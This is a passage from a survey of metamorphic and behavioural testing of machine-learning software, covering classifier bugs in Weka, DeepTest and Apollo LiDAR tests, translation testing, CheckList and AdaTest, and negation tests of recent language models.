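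Metamorphic testing can look for errors in both learning code and trained models, but the relations are justified differently. To test learning code, the tester changes the training data, trains again and compares the results. The relation follows from the mathematics of the algorithm, so testers can often prove it. To test a trained driving network, the tester changes an image of the road, for example by adding rain. The assumption that rain never changes the correct steering angle comes from what people know about driving, and nobody can prove it.

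### Changing the training data

Murphy, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Properties of Machine Learning Applications for Use in Metamorphic Testing*, looked for data changes whose effect on a learning program a tester could predict. Murphy (2008), in *Using Metamorphic Testing at Runtime to Detect Defects in Applications*, lists the six classes of change they found. The last column below applies them to the simplest classifier, nearest neighbour, which gives a new case the label of the most similar training example.

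| Class | Change | Example that leaves a nearest-neighbour prediction the same |
|---|---|---|
| Additive | Add a constant to the numbers | Add 5 to every feature, in the training data and the new case |
| Multiplicative | Multiply the numbers by a constant | Double every feature, in the training data and the new case |
| Permutative | Shuffle the order | Shuffle the training examples |
| Invertive | Reverse the order | List the training examples backwards |
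| Inclusive | Add an element | Add the new case to the training data, with the label it just received |
| Exclusive | Remove an element | Delete an example that isn't the nearest one |

(Shuffling and reversing are only safe if no two examples are equally close, which will matter below.)

The same classes apply to other kinds of program. Some network intrusion detectors count how often each byte value occurs in a message and compare the counts with normal traffic. Shuffling the bytes doesn't change the counts, so the detector should raise an alarm for both the original and the shuffled message or for neither.

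One of the programs Murphy's group tested was SVM-Light, which trains a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two classes by the widest possible margin. In theory, the order of the training data should not affect the result, but SVM-Light gave different results when the group shuffled the data.

### A worked example

Xie, Ho and colleagues (2010), in *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing*, defined eleven relations specifically for classifiers. Their paper includes a dataset small enough to work through by hand, with six training examples of four features each and the new case (9, 5, 8, 15).

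The distance between two cases is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The differences for example 6 are 2, 3, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 18, so the distance is about 4.2.

| Example | Features | Label | Correct distance | Faulty distance | Faulty distance after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11, 3, 9, 4 | 0 | 11.4 | 11 | 2 |
| 2 | 4, 8, 10, 11 | 2 | 7.3 | 4 | 5 |
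| 3 | 18, 12, 4, 8 | 0 | 14.0 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 1, 11, 6, 18 | 0 | 10.6 | 3 | 8 |
| 5 | 10, 13, 10, 5 | 0 | 13.0 | 10 | 1 |
| 6 | 7, 2, 10, 14 | 1 | 4.2 | 1 | 2 |

Example 6 is the nearest, so a correct program answers 1.

The faulty columns show the effect of a fault that Xie and colleagues planted in a real program. The code overwrites the running total with each squared difference instead of adding to it, so only the last feature counts. The faulty program still finds example 6 nearest and outputs 1, so this test doesn't reveal the fault.

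If we swap the first and last features everywhere, including in the new case, a correct program must give the same answer, because a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. But the faulty program now uses only what used to be the first feature, so it picks example 5 and answers 0, which exposes the fault. Doubling every number would not have exposed it, because the faulty distances would all double and example 6 would stay the nearest.

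Other relations seem just as reasonable but can fail even when the code is correct. Programs often classify an input by a vote among the k nearest examples. With k = 3, the nearest are examples 6, 2 and 4, with labels 1, 2 and 0. Suppose the program breaks this three-way tie by picking the lowest label, 0. If we swap the names of labels 0 and 1 throughout the data, we expect the answer to become 1. But the vote is still tied, so the program still answers 0.

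Relations can also fail without a tie. Suppose the seven nearest examples to a new photograph are three cats, two dogs and two foxes, and the next two are dogs. The program answers "cat". Deleting all the foxes from the training data should leave the answer unchanged, because the program didn't call the photograph a fox. But the next two dogs move into the top seven, dogs now win the vote four to three, and the answer changes to "dog", even though the code follows the algorithm correctly. Xie and colleagues point out that the answer can't change this way if the winning label has more than half the votes to begin with.

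They use guaranteed relations to look for faults in the code, and expected ones to check whether the algorithm behaves as its users want. When k neighbours vote, only six of the eleven relations are guaranteed for any k. All eleven hold when k = 1, as long as no two examples tie for nearest.

This classification is easy to get wrong. Xie and colleagues state the rescaling relation for any subset of the features, but their proof covers only the case where every feature changes in the same way. Multiplying only the second feature in the table above by 10, as a switch from centimetres to millimetres would, makes example 1 the nearest, at a distance of 22.9 against 30.1 for example 6. The answer changes from 1 to 0 even though the code is correct. The wider relation holds only if the program first puts all the features on a common scale.

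### Faults in Weka

Xie and colleagues tested two classifiers in Weka, an open-source collection of machine learning programs, on random data. The nearest-neighbour program satisfied every guaranteed relation but broke four of the expected ones. Ties caused some of the violations. Weka also gave every possible label a small share of the vote before it counted the neighbours. In the example above, the file allows labels from 0 to 5, so labels 3, 4 and 5 each got a probability of about 4%, although no training example has them.

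The other program was naive Bayes, which scores each label by

P(label) × P(a₁ | label) × P(a₂ | label) × …

and picks the label with the highest score. P(label) is the label's share of the training data, and P(a₁ | label) estimates how likely the new case's first feature would be if the label were correct. The method is "naive" because multiplying these probabilities treats the features as independent.

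This program broke guaranteed relations, partly because it rounded each value to a multiple of the average gap in the training data. Suppose a feature takes the values 2, 5, 7, 7 and 10. The gaps between different values are 3, 2 and 3, which average about 2.67, so a new case with the value 6 rounds to 5.33. Adding 1 to every value, including the new case, should not change the prediction. The training values still round to the same multiples as before, but the new case is now 7, which rounds to 8. This changes its position relative to the training data and can change the prediction.

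Another violation is less clearly a fault. Weka added 1 to the count of each label so that a label with no examples would still have a small probability. With eight examples and six possible labels, an unused label got a probability of 1/14, or about 7%. Xie and colleagues counted this as a defect because it broke a relation that naive Bayes should satisfy, and they recommended making the correction optional. But this correction, known as the Laplace correction, is deliberate, so whether it is a defect depends on which version of naive Bayes Weka was supposed to implement.

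Xie and colleagues tested how many faults the relations could catch by using a tool to make small changes to the code, such as replacing one arithmetic operator with another. With 300 random inputs, the relations exposed 19 of 24 faulty versions of nearest neighbour and 20 of 26 faulty versions of naive Bayes. Xie and colleagues put the real detection rate at about 90% for both, because seven of the eleven faults that escaped had no effect in these tests. That seems generous, since faults in code that the tests never run should still count.

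The most effective relations would have been hard to guess. Rescaling exposed none of the nearest-neighbour faults but 18 of those in naive Bayes. For nearest neighbour, renaming the labels and removing a class worked best, catching 15 faults each. Both relations are guaranteed to hold only when k = 1, so the testers had to use that setting.

The most useful result came from comparing metamorphic testing with cross-validation, the usual way to evaluate a classifier. In cross-validation, a developer hides part of the labelled data, trains on the rest, measures the error on the hidden part, and repeats this with other parts. On the easiest of three groups of simulated datasets, the correct nearest-neighbour program had an error rate of 0.06%, and the version that ignored all but the last feature had a rate of 1.55%, which most developers would be happy with. Metamorphic testing exposed this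 fault, as well as the faults in five versions of naive Bayes that had exactly the same error rate as the correct program, 0.07%.

*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (2018) applied the same approach to a support vector machine and a deep neural network, and caught 71% of the inserted bugs.

### Rain, fog and steering angles

In *DeepTest*, Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) studied the other kind of error, where the code works but the network has learned to drive badly. They tested Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, three networks that steer a car from camera images and had come second, third and sixth in a public contest run by the online school Udacity.

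The tool made nine kinds of change to real road pictures. It could adjust the brightness or contrast, blur the picture, shift, stretch, slant or rotate it, or add rain or fog with Photoshop filters. It also combined changes, keeping the combinations that raised neuron coverage. The correct steering angle should stay about the same because the road itself is unchanged.

"About the same" needs a number, because slightly different angles can all be safe. Tian and colleagues based the tolerance on the network's ordinary error. Let h be the angle that the human driver chose, and let s be the network's angle for the changed picture. The output passes if

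(h − s)² ≤ λ × MSE.

MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original pictures, and λ is a constant the tester chooses. The experiments mostly used λ = 5.

This test compares the network's output with a human's answer rather than with the network's answer to the original picture, so it needs labelled data and isn't a pure metamorphic relation. A network that is badly wrong about a picture will fail even if its answer doesn't change at all when fog appears.

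The tolerance is also wide. The networks output angles from −1 to 1, which represents 25 degrees in either direction. Chauffeur's MSE was 0.06, so with λ = 5 the squared error could be as high as 0.3. That allows an error of about 0.55, or nearly 14 degrees. The same calculation gives 12.5 degrees for Rambo and almost 18 for Epoch, which had the largest MSE. A less accurate network gets an easier test, so the number of failures is a poor way to compare networks.

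With these settings, the tool reported 6,339 erroneous behaviours:

| Change | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single simple changes | 152 | 129 | 49 |
| Rain | 650 | 64 | 27 |
| Fog | 201 | 135 | 4,112 |
| Combined changes | 89 | 65 | 666 |

Rambo in fog accounts for 4,112 failures, almost two thirds of the total, and these may well have a single cause. The total also depends heavily on λ. For the simple changes, the count falls from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 330 at λ = 5 and 3 at λ = 10. The fog failures are much less sensitive to λ, and the 2,801 that remain at λ = 10 are better evidence of a real problem than the total is.

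Tian and colleagues then reviewed the reported errors and judged 130 of them, about 2%, to be false alarms, though they acknowledge that this was subjective. Retraining the Epoch network with some of the rainy and foggy pictures reduced its MSE from 0.18 to 0.10 on other foggy pictures and from 0.13 to 0.07 on other rainy ones. Its error on the original pictures also fell slightly.

### Stray points in a laser scan

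The Udacity networks were contest entries that produced only a steering angle. In early 2018, two researchers tested part of Apollo, the software the Chinese company Baidu developed for its self-driving vehicles.

Apollo detects obstacles partly with *LiDAR*, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and records where they bounce back. Each scan is a cloud of more than 100,000 points. The software uses a map to discard points outside the drivable area, such as those from buildings and trees. A neural network then searches the remaining points for cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

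This design gives a simple relation. If O is the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in a scan, and O′ is the set it finds after someone adds a few stray points outside the drivable area, then

O ⊆ O′.

Every obstacle in the first set should also be in the second. An insect 100 metres away, well off the road, shouldn't stop the system from detecting a pedestrian in front of the car.

The researchers took real scans that Baidu published, added random points outside the drivable area, and ran the software on both versions. For simplicity, they compared only the number of obstacles detected, and reported a violation when the software found fewer in the scan with added points. This misses cases where one obstacle disappears and a false one appears elsewhere.

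| Points added | Pairs of scans | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 27 (2.7%) |
| 100 | 1,000 | 121 (12.1%) |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 335 (33.5%) |

In one case, adding ten points to a scan made the system stop detecting a pedestrian. In another, adding a thousand points, less than 1% of a normal scan, made it stop detecting three cars.

The researchers reported the problem to Baidu on March 10, 2018. Baidu's team confirmed the error on March 19 and suggested training the network on altered scans. On March 18, a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The Uber carried the same model of LiDAR sensor, but it ran different software that the researchers could not examine, so their test doesn't explain the crash.

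This test is stronger than DeepTest's in one respect, because its relation follows from Baidu's own description of what the software should ignore, which leaves no tolerance to argue about. But the percentages don't measure how often an Apollo car would miss a pedestrian. In some pairs, the obstacle that vanished may have been a false detection. The test also left out the part of Apollo that tracks objects from one scan to the next, which might compensate when an obstacle disappears for a moment.

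### When the changed input is the problem

An objection to all the driving tests is that the changed input may look unlike anything a car would meet, or the change may alter what the car should do. Shifting a picture sideways makes the car appear to be in a different part of the lane, where a good driver would steer differently. One of the false alarms Tian and colleagues published came from a picture shifted by 50 pixels in each direction. They also admit that their rain and fog may not match any real weather, because real weather depends on details such as the position of the sun and the size of the raindrops.

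Their main defence was a filter. For each simple change at each strength, such as a rotation of 6 degrees, they calculated the network's mean squared error over all the changed pictures. They kept the change only if this was close to the error on the originals:

|MSE(changed) − MSE(original)| ≤ ε.

Tian and colleagues set ε to 0.03. The rationale for the filter is that if a 30-degree rotation produces large errors everywhere, the correct steering angle has probably changed and the human labels no longer apply. This is reasonable, but the filter can't distinguish a bad test from a bad network. If a network handled every slightly rotated picture dangerously, its average error would also rise sharply, and the filter would discard the evidence. They didn't apply the filter to rain, fog or combined changes, which produced about 95% of the reported errors.

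A violation can be hard to interpret even when its cause is known. Engineers at the Fraunhofer Center in Maryland tested a drone in a simulator by rotating everything around it, which shouldn't affect how it flies. The drone had trouble landing in some orientations because the engineers had rotated all the objects but not the sun, so a shadow fell across the landing pad. Strictly speaking, this was a false alarm, because the scenes weren't equivalent. But real landing pads have shadows too, and the engineers later fitted a vision sensor that was less sensitive to light.

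Another response is to produce more realistic pictures. DeepRoad, a 2018 tool, used a *generative adversarial network*, in which one network generates pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. It learned from photographs of real rain and snow, then added similar weather to pictures of dry roads. The results look much better than those of a Photoshop filter, but a network that regenerates the whole picture may also move a lane marking or erase a car.

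A simulator avoids that problem because its programmers decide where the road and the other cars are. They can change the weather and leave everything else in place. The car can also drive through the scene, so a tester can see whether it recovers from a steering error or leaves the road. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) compared this kind of test with checking a steering network's answers on a fixed set of pictures. Tests on the fixed pictures missed many of the safety violations that appeared when the network was driving, because small errors can add up. Realism is again a concern with simulated scenes, since a network may behave differently on computer graphics than on a real street.

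Later work extended these tests to more sensors and more complete systems. *LiRTest* (2022) applied simulated weather and geometric changes to LiDAR scans. A later tool, designed to produce natural-looking scans, found 181,547 inconsistencies across five obstacle detectors, and retraining on its scans made the detectors more robust. Zhang, Towey and colleagues returned to Apollo in *Metamorphic Testing Harness for the Baidu Apollo Perception-Camera Module* (2023). They found that its camera software detected obstacles inconsistently when they changed the brightness of only part of a scene.

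By 2025, researchers were combining simulators with *diffusion models*, image generators that can repaint a picture from a written instruction. The simulator supplies the road and traffic, and the diffusion model adds snow or darkness. A separate program then compares the simulator's picture with the repainted one and rejects the repainted one if the road has moved.

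## CheckList and behavioural tests for language software (2018–2022)

It is harder to change a sentence without altering its meaning than to change a picture without altering what it shows. A road looks much the same in a slightly darkened photograph, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. The outputs can also be harder to compare. The difference between two steering angles can be measured in degrees, whereas two good translations of the same sentence may share few words.

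### Translating near-identical sentences

*Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (He, Meister and Su, 2019) compares the grammar of translations instead of their words. If a tester replaces one noun or adjective with a similar one, the translation should usually keep the same structure. Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" into Chinese, as well as the same sentence with "cute people". With "tall people", the Chinese sentence meant "I live on campus, I am tall."

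Their tool works in four steps:

1. It hides one noun or adjective and asks BERT, a language model that Google trained to guess missing words, for words that fit the gap.
2. It sends the original sentence and all the variants to the translation service.
3. A parser labels the grammatical relations in each translation, such as which word is the subject of which verb.
4. The tool counts the relations of each type, adds up the differences between the original's translation and each variant's, and reports the variants that differ most if the total exceeds a threshold.

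For example, suppose the translation of the original sentence has one subject, one object and three modifiers, and the translation of a variant has two subjects and nothing else. The distance is 1 + 1 + 3 = 5, which exceeds the threshold of 4 that He and colleagues recommend for finding as many errors as possible.

"Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation" (2020) tested Google's and Bing's translations into Chinese of 200 sentences from CNN articles and variants of them, about 2,000 sentences in all. Its tool flagged 92 of the original sentences for Google, and 64 of those cases (about 70%) contained a real translation error. For Bing, it flagged 100, of which 70 contained a real error.

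These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works. A case counted as a success if either the original sentence or its most different variant was badly translated, and errors in the originals were common, with 55 in the cases flagged for Google and 60 in those for Bing. Flagging sentences at random would also have found some of these errors, but He and colleagues inspected only the sentences the method flagged.

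A large change in grammatical structure seems to be a sign of a translation error, and better evidence for this comes from changing how the translations were compared. Comparing them letter by letter lowered the precision to 55% for Google and 59% for Bing. Flagging only large differences in grammar, with a threshold of about 15, raised it to 86% for Bing, though the tool then found fewer errors.

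Some of the errors were serious. Bing omitted "to Congress" when translating a sentence about a man who pleaded guilty to "lying to Congress", and lying alone is not usually a crime. It also translated "the South", meaning the southern United States, as South Korea. Google translated "bastions of privilege" correctly but changed "prisoners of privilege" to mean the privilege of prisoners.

The false alarms had several causes. BERT sometimes proposed a word that made the sentence nonsensical, such as "on the fact" in place of "on the way", the parser made mistakes, and some phrases have two correct translations with different structures, such as "10 years from now" and "after 10 years". Like the expected relations for classifiers in the previous section, this relation is only an expectation about how translation usually works, so a person has to check each report.

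Later tools compared other properties of the translations, including their meaning. One of these tools, TransRepair, also tries to repair the errors it finds, according to *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024).

### The CheckList procedure

Structure-invariant testing checks one relation on one task. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed CheckList, a procedure that helps testers decide what to check on any language task. Developers normally measure a model's accuracy on labelled examples held back from training. But these examples come from the same source as the training examples, so a shortcut that works on one set often works on the other. A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kinds of sentence the model gets wrong.

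The tester starts with an empty table whose rows are capabilities the task might require and whose columns are three types of test. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest ten capabilities: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, pronouns, who did what to whom, and logic. The tester tries to fill every cell that makes sense for the task.

Suppose an airline uses a program to sort tweets into positive, negative and neutral, a task known as *sentiment analysis*. To test negation, the tester could write a *minimum functionality test*, which is a set of simple sentences with known answers. A template produces the sentences:

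I (negation) (positive verb) the (thing).

A template that combines two negations ("didn't", "can't say I"), two verbs ("love", "like") and three things ("food", "flight", "service") produces 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 sentences, such as "I can't say I like the service." All of them are negative, so the tester writes the label once. If the program classifies nine of them as positive or neutral, its failure rate is 75%. Google's commercial service failed 76.4% of the tests that Ribeiro and colleagues made from a template like this.

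Thinking of words for the gaps is tedious, so the CheckList software gets suggestions from a *masked language model*, such as BERT. For "I really ___ the flight", RoBERTa's suggestions include "enjoyed", "liked", "loved" and "regret". The tester sorts these into positive, negative and neutral lists and can reuse the lists in other templates.

To test how a program handles names, the tester could write an invariance test. The tester takes a real, unlabelled tweet, such as one in which a customer misses a particular plane in San Jose, and changes "San Jose" to "Denver". The sentiment should stay the same. Ribeiro and colleagues counted a failure only if the predicted label changed and its probability moved by more than 0.1, so a program passes if the probability only moves from 51% to 49%.

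A directional test of vocabulary could add "You are lame." to the end of a tweet addressed to an airline. The added sentence shouldn't make the result more positive, so the test fails if the program's positive score rises by more than 0.1, for example from 0.30 to 0.45. The tester doesn't need to know whether the original tweet was a complaint or a compliment.

Invariance and directional tests are metamorphic tests, and CheckList took them from that literature. Minimum functionality tests are ordinary tests with a known answer, which templates make easy to write. It helps to have both kinds because a program that answers "neutral" to everything passes every invariance and directional test, but fails a minimum functionality test that expects "negative" for "I didn't love the food."

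### Five sentiment models

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in November 2019, and got similar results the following April. They also tested BERT and RoBERTa after training them on film reviews, where they had accuracies of 92.7% and 94.8%. The table gives a selection of the failure rates, in per cent:

| Test | Type | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
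|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "That cabin crew is extraordinary." | Minimum functionality | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| "That is a private aircraft." | Minimum functionality | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
| "The food is not poor." | Minimum functionality | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." | Minimum functionality | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
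| Swap place names | Invariance | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Swap people's names | Invariance | 2.4 | 15.1 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 2.4 |
| Add a random link or username | Invariance | 9.6 | 13.4 | 24.8 | 11.4 | 7.4 |
| Add a positive phrase | Directional | 12.6 | 12.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 10.2 |
| Add a negative phrase | Directional | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |

BERT and RoBERTa had not learned to answer "neutral", because the film reviews they were trained on had only positive and negative labels, so they did very badly on neutral sentences like the one about the private aircraft. On almost all the other tests they did better than the commercial services. This surprised Ribeiro and colleagues, because the companies advertised their services for social media and kept improving them with customers' feedback.

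The negation results show that a high accuracy figure can hide specific failures. BERT classified 91.5% of the film reviews containing a negation correctly, but it failed 84.8% of the tests that ended with "but it wasn't".

Other tasks had similar problems. One was deciding whether two questions on the website Quora mean the same thing, a task on which BERT and RoBERTa had beaten the human score. If question A duplicates question B, then B always duplicates A, yet swapping the two questions changed BERT's answer 4.4% of the time and RoBERTa's 2.2%.

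A larger BERT model answered questions about short passages. When the passage was "John is not a doctor, Mary is" and the question was "Who is a doctor?", it wrongly chose the man in 89.1% of the tests. When the man was the doctor, it wrongly chose the woman in only 3.2%. With "secretary" the pattern reversed. The model wrongly chose the man in 4.0% of the tests and the woman in 60.5%. All four versions have the same grammar, so trouble with negation can't explain the gap by itself, and the model must have been using whether the names were male or female.

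### Two trials with testers

Ribeiro and colleagues first tried CheckList with the Microsoft team responsible for the sentiment service in the table. The team already tested the service heavily and had its own tests for negation and emojis. In a session of about five hours, it thought of roughly 30 tests and had time to implement about 20. Some covered things the researchers hadn't thought of, such as hashtags like "#IHateYou" and implied complaints like "I wish it was good". The team discovered many bugs it hadn't known about and said it would adopt the method. However, there was no comparison group, and the researchers helped write the code.

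The other trial was an experiment with 18 people who had experience with language models, eight from industry and ten from universities. They had two hours to test BERT on the Quora task. A third of them got no guidance, a third got the list of capabilities, and a third got the list plus the template tools. These are the averages per person:

| | No guidance | Capabilities | Capabilities and templates |
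|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 5.8 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Examples per test | 7.3 | 5.0 | 198 |
| Capabilities tested | 3.2 | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Bugs worth fixing | 2.2 | 5.5 | 6.2 |

The participants judged for themselves which bugs were worth fixing, but another person who rated the same bugs reached almost the same totals. Most of the improvement came from the list of capabilities. The templates multiplied the number of examples by about 40 but added less than one bug per person, a difference that could easily be due to chance in groups of six.

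This experiment doesn't test the metamorphic part of CheckList at all. To save time, the researchers asked everyone to write only minimum functionality tests.

### When the swapped word matters

An invariance test assumes that the change doesn't affect the right answer. This is usually true when the change swaps one place name for another, but not always. For example, replacing "Newark" with "Hawaii" in the tweet "They've diverted us to Newark for the night" makes it sound much happier.

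Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, measured how often automatically generated tests have the wrong expected label. They generated 8,000 tests with four tools that change words in a sentence, one of which was CheckList. The models under test appeared to fail 3,262 of them. Three people then labelled each of 500 randomly chosen failures. In 44% of cases, the majority disagreed with the tool's expected label, so the failure was a false alarm. For example, one tool changed "a frustrating patchwork" to "a sparkling patchwork" but kept the review's negative label.

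The 44% false-alarm rate pools all four tools. CheckList's own rate was probably lower, because it only swapped names, places and numbers and expanded or contracted phrases, which is safer than replacing an adjective. Huang and colleagues built a filter that scores how well a changed sentence keeps its meaning and how natural it sounds. The filter cut the share of false alarms from 44% to about 26%, which still leaves many reported failures to check by hand.

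Another way to avoid bad test sentences is to build each one from parts that already belong together. *Intergenerational Test Generation for Natural Language Processing Applications* (2023) presents NLPLego, which splits a sentence into a core and its optional phrases, then puts the phrases back one at a time. About 95.7% of the errors it reported were real.

### A failure rate belongs to its template

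Even when every test is valid, the failure rate may be a poor guide to how the program behaves in use. The table above has two tests of negation, and Microsoft's service failed 18.8% of one and 100% of the other. The average is 59.4%, but it would change with every new template. It also doesn't estimate how often real customers meet the problem, because nobody knows how many of them write sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

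Adding more examples from the same template doesn't improve a test much. A template with 1,000 fill-ins produces 1,000 sentences of the same shape, and they may all pass or fail for the same reason.

In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable* (2022), Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and CheckList co-author Sameer Singh tested how much the wording of templates affects measured bias. They took seven templates that other researchers had used to look for gender bias in sentiment analysis, such as "The situation makes (person) feel (emotion)." They wrote 40 new versions with about the same meaning, such as "(Person) is feeling (emotion) due to the situation." For each version, they tested statistically whether RoBERTa gave more positive scores to sentences about men or about women.

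The conclusion about bias changed for 13 of the 40 versions. In nine, a significant bias towards men disappeared, in three a new one appeared, and in one the bias switched to women. These counts alone may exaggerate the problem, because a result can gain or lose statistical significance without changing much. But the effect sizes changed too. In a fill-in-the-gap task with the template "(person) is (trait)", 22% of positive traits were more strongly linked with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised this share to 67%, and changing it to "can be described as" lowered it to 6%.

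*The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022), written at the same time, reports that such choices can also change which model appears less biased. This matters to a company that uses a bias test when choosing a model to buy.

Templates are more reliable when the tester only wants to know whether a problem exists. A program that labels "The food is not poor" as negative has made an error, however it handles other sentences. A pass is much weaker evidence than a failure. All three commercial services correctly treated sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this showed only that the services were "not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

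### Letting a language model propose the tests

Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, started from fairness tests that Microsoft's sentiment analysis service had passed and used the language model GPT-3 to generate similar ones. They soon found that the service rated "I am a racial minority" as negative.

The tool AdaTest splits the work of writing tests between a language model and a person. The person picks a topic and supplies a few tests, which may all pass. AdaTest prompts GPT-3 with about seven of them and collects between 25 and 150 new suggestions. It runs these through the program under test and sorts them by how badly the program did. The person reviews the top few and keeps the valid ones. AdaTest includes these in its next prompt, so the suggestions gradually move towards sentences that cause failures.

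One user, for instance, looked for negative sentences that Microsoft's service would rate as positive. The first sentence, a flat statement that something was not good, got a positive score of 0. Over the next rounds, a milder complaint about pizza scored 0.28 and one about escargot scored 0.6. GPT-3 later suggested "I didn't think the eggs were very good", which scored 0.94.

AdaTest needs a human oracle because GPT-3 also generated bad tests. For example, it produced "I'm tired of being silenced" for a topic where no sentence was supposed to be negative. The person judges only the few cases that look most promising.

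Ribeiro and Lundberg compared AdaTest with CheckList in an experiment with ten experts. Each expert had eight minutes per task to find failures in Microsoft's sentiment service or in GPT-2's next-word suggestions. The experts found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList. Some of these failures were in topics where the original CheckList tests had failure rates of 0% to 4%. For example, the service correctly rated "I really liked this place" as positive but rated "I really like this place" as neutral, a difference that a tester probably wouldn't write a separate template to check.

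Another 24 people with no technical background, half of them progressive and half conservative, looked for harmless political statements that a moderation program would flag as toxic. They found about ten times as many per minute with AdaTest as when they wrote the statements themselves. They always used AdaTest last, so some of the gain came from practice, but Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice accounts for a factor of 2.5 at most. Outside reviewers judged only half as many statements realistic when participants wrote on behalf of their political opponents as when they wrote for their own side.

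AdaTest partly answers the objection that templates cover only what their writers thought of. A team at a large software company had already used CheckList on a program that finds tasks in emails. The team had checked that changing the name in "Karen will implement the feature" didn't affect the output, but hadn't thought of changing "Karen" to "I". AdaTest revealed that the program failed on that change.

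AdaTest doesn't solve the problem with failure rates, and arguably makes it worse. Like DeepXplore, which searched for disagreements between neural networks, AdaTest searches for failures, so the number it finds depends on how long the search continues.

The failures can also serve as training data, but training on them can introduce new failures. Ribeiro and Lundberg trained RoBERTa on examples from CheckList templates for a few failing topics. This often fixed those topics but broke others, apparently because the model had learned a shortcut that fitted the template. Accuracy on a difficult outside dataset of question pairs fell from 44.4% to 32.9%. Training on AdaTest examples, with new rounds of testing after each fix, raised it to 53.8%.

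Researchers have kept developing the approach. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) presents AdaTest++, which displays the topics as a tree and lets the person answer "not sure". The tool *AdaT²* (October 2026) adapts its tests to conversational agents that serve customers of airlines, shops, telecoms companies and banks.

### How newer models do

The models in the 2020 table are long out of date, and the suites that Ribeiro and colleagues published are no longer very hard. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Functionality learning through specification instructions*, ran them on models that follow written instructions, including GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT. They combined the accuracy A on an ordinary dataset with the average pass rate S on the suite, using the harmonic mean:

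G = 2AS / (A + S).

GPT-3.5 scored 93.07 on sentiment, which requires S to be at least 87% even if the model's ordinary accuracy was 100%. It did worse at recognising duplicate questions (74.81) and much worse at answering questions about a passage (14.39). Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the passage score to 64.17. The scoring accepted only exact matches, so the examples probably taught the model to give shorter answers, which has little to do with understanding the passage.

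Luz de Araujo and Roth also gave the models rules stating what the suite expected, such as "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". This often helped the larger models. The rules worked for conventions, such as when to call a sentence neutral, but did the most harm on tests of negation, antonyms and pronouns, since a model that has trouble with negation can't follow a rule about it.

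In 2025, Racharak, Ragkhitwetsagul and colleagues (2025), in *Test It Before You Trust It*, wrote CheckList-style tests for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, starting from 50 chat messages. They report that the tests exposed various linguistic bugs. With only 50 messages, though, a single failure moves a pass rate by two points. Some of the relations are also doubtful. One is supposed to reverse a question's meaning, but the example changes "common" to "not uncommon", which means nearly the same thing. Another treats "I'm so tried" as a harmless typo for "I'm so tired". A model could fail either test by reading carefully. (LLMORPH, a later tool, applies metamorphic relations to language models on a larger scale.)

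Negation is still difficult for much newer models. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues asked models pairs of questions that can't share a correct answer, such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" Among pairs where the model answered the ordinary question correctly, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer for the negated question in only 48.0% of cases, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%.

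Yoon and colleagues checked that the questions were grammatical and unambiguous, though they are odd enough that a person might take "What is not the capital of Spain?" for a typo. They also found that the open models they tested were more likely to repeat an answer when they were more confident in it, although knowing the answer should make it easier to avoid.

Exact wording also still affects models' accuracy. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation is written with a prefix, such as "un-", rather than with the word "not".

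Another weakness of a public suite is that developers can train their models to pass it. A model trained this way should do well on the published wording and worse on a paraphrase. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026) looked for this pattern in GPT-6 Luna, which had shown almost no bias when asked to rate how intelligent or moral the people in different places are. Its ratings stayed close together, near the middle of the scale, under several new wordings, so there was no sign that it had been trained to pass the test. However, when the study identified places by their coordinates and reversed the rating scale, the model refused to answer 61% of the questions about intelligence, up from 10%.

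## Metamorphic tests of large language models (2021–2026)

Most of the programs that CheckList tested chose from a short list of labels, such as positive, negative and neutral. *Large language models*, such as those behind ChatGPT, write free text and can answer the same question differently each time. Testers therefore have to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, and whether any difference comes from the change to the question or from chance.

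### Comparing free-text answers

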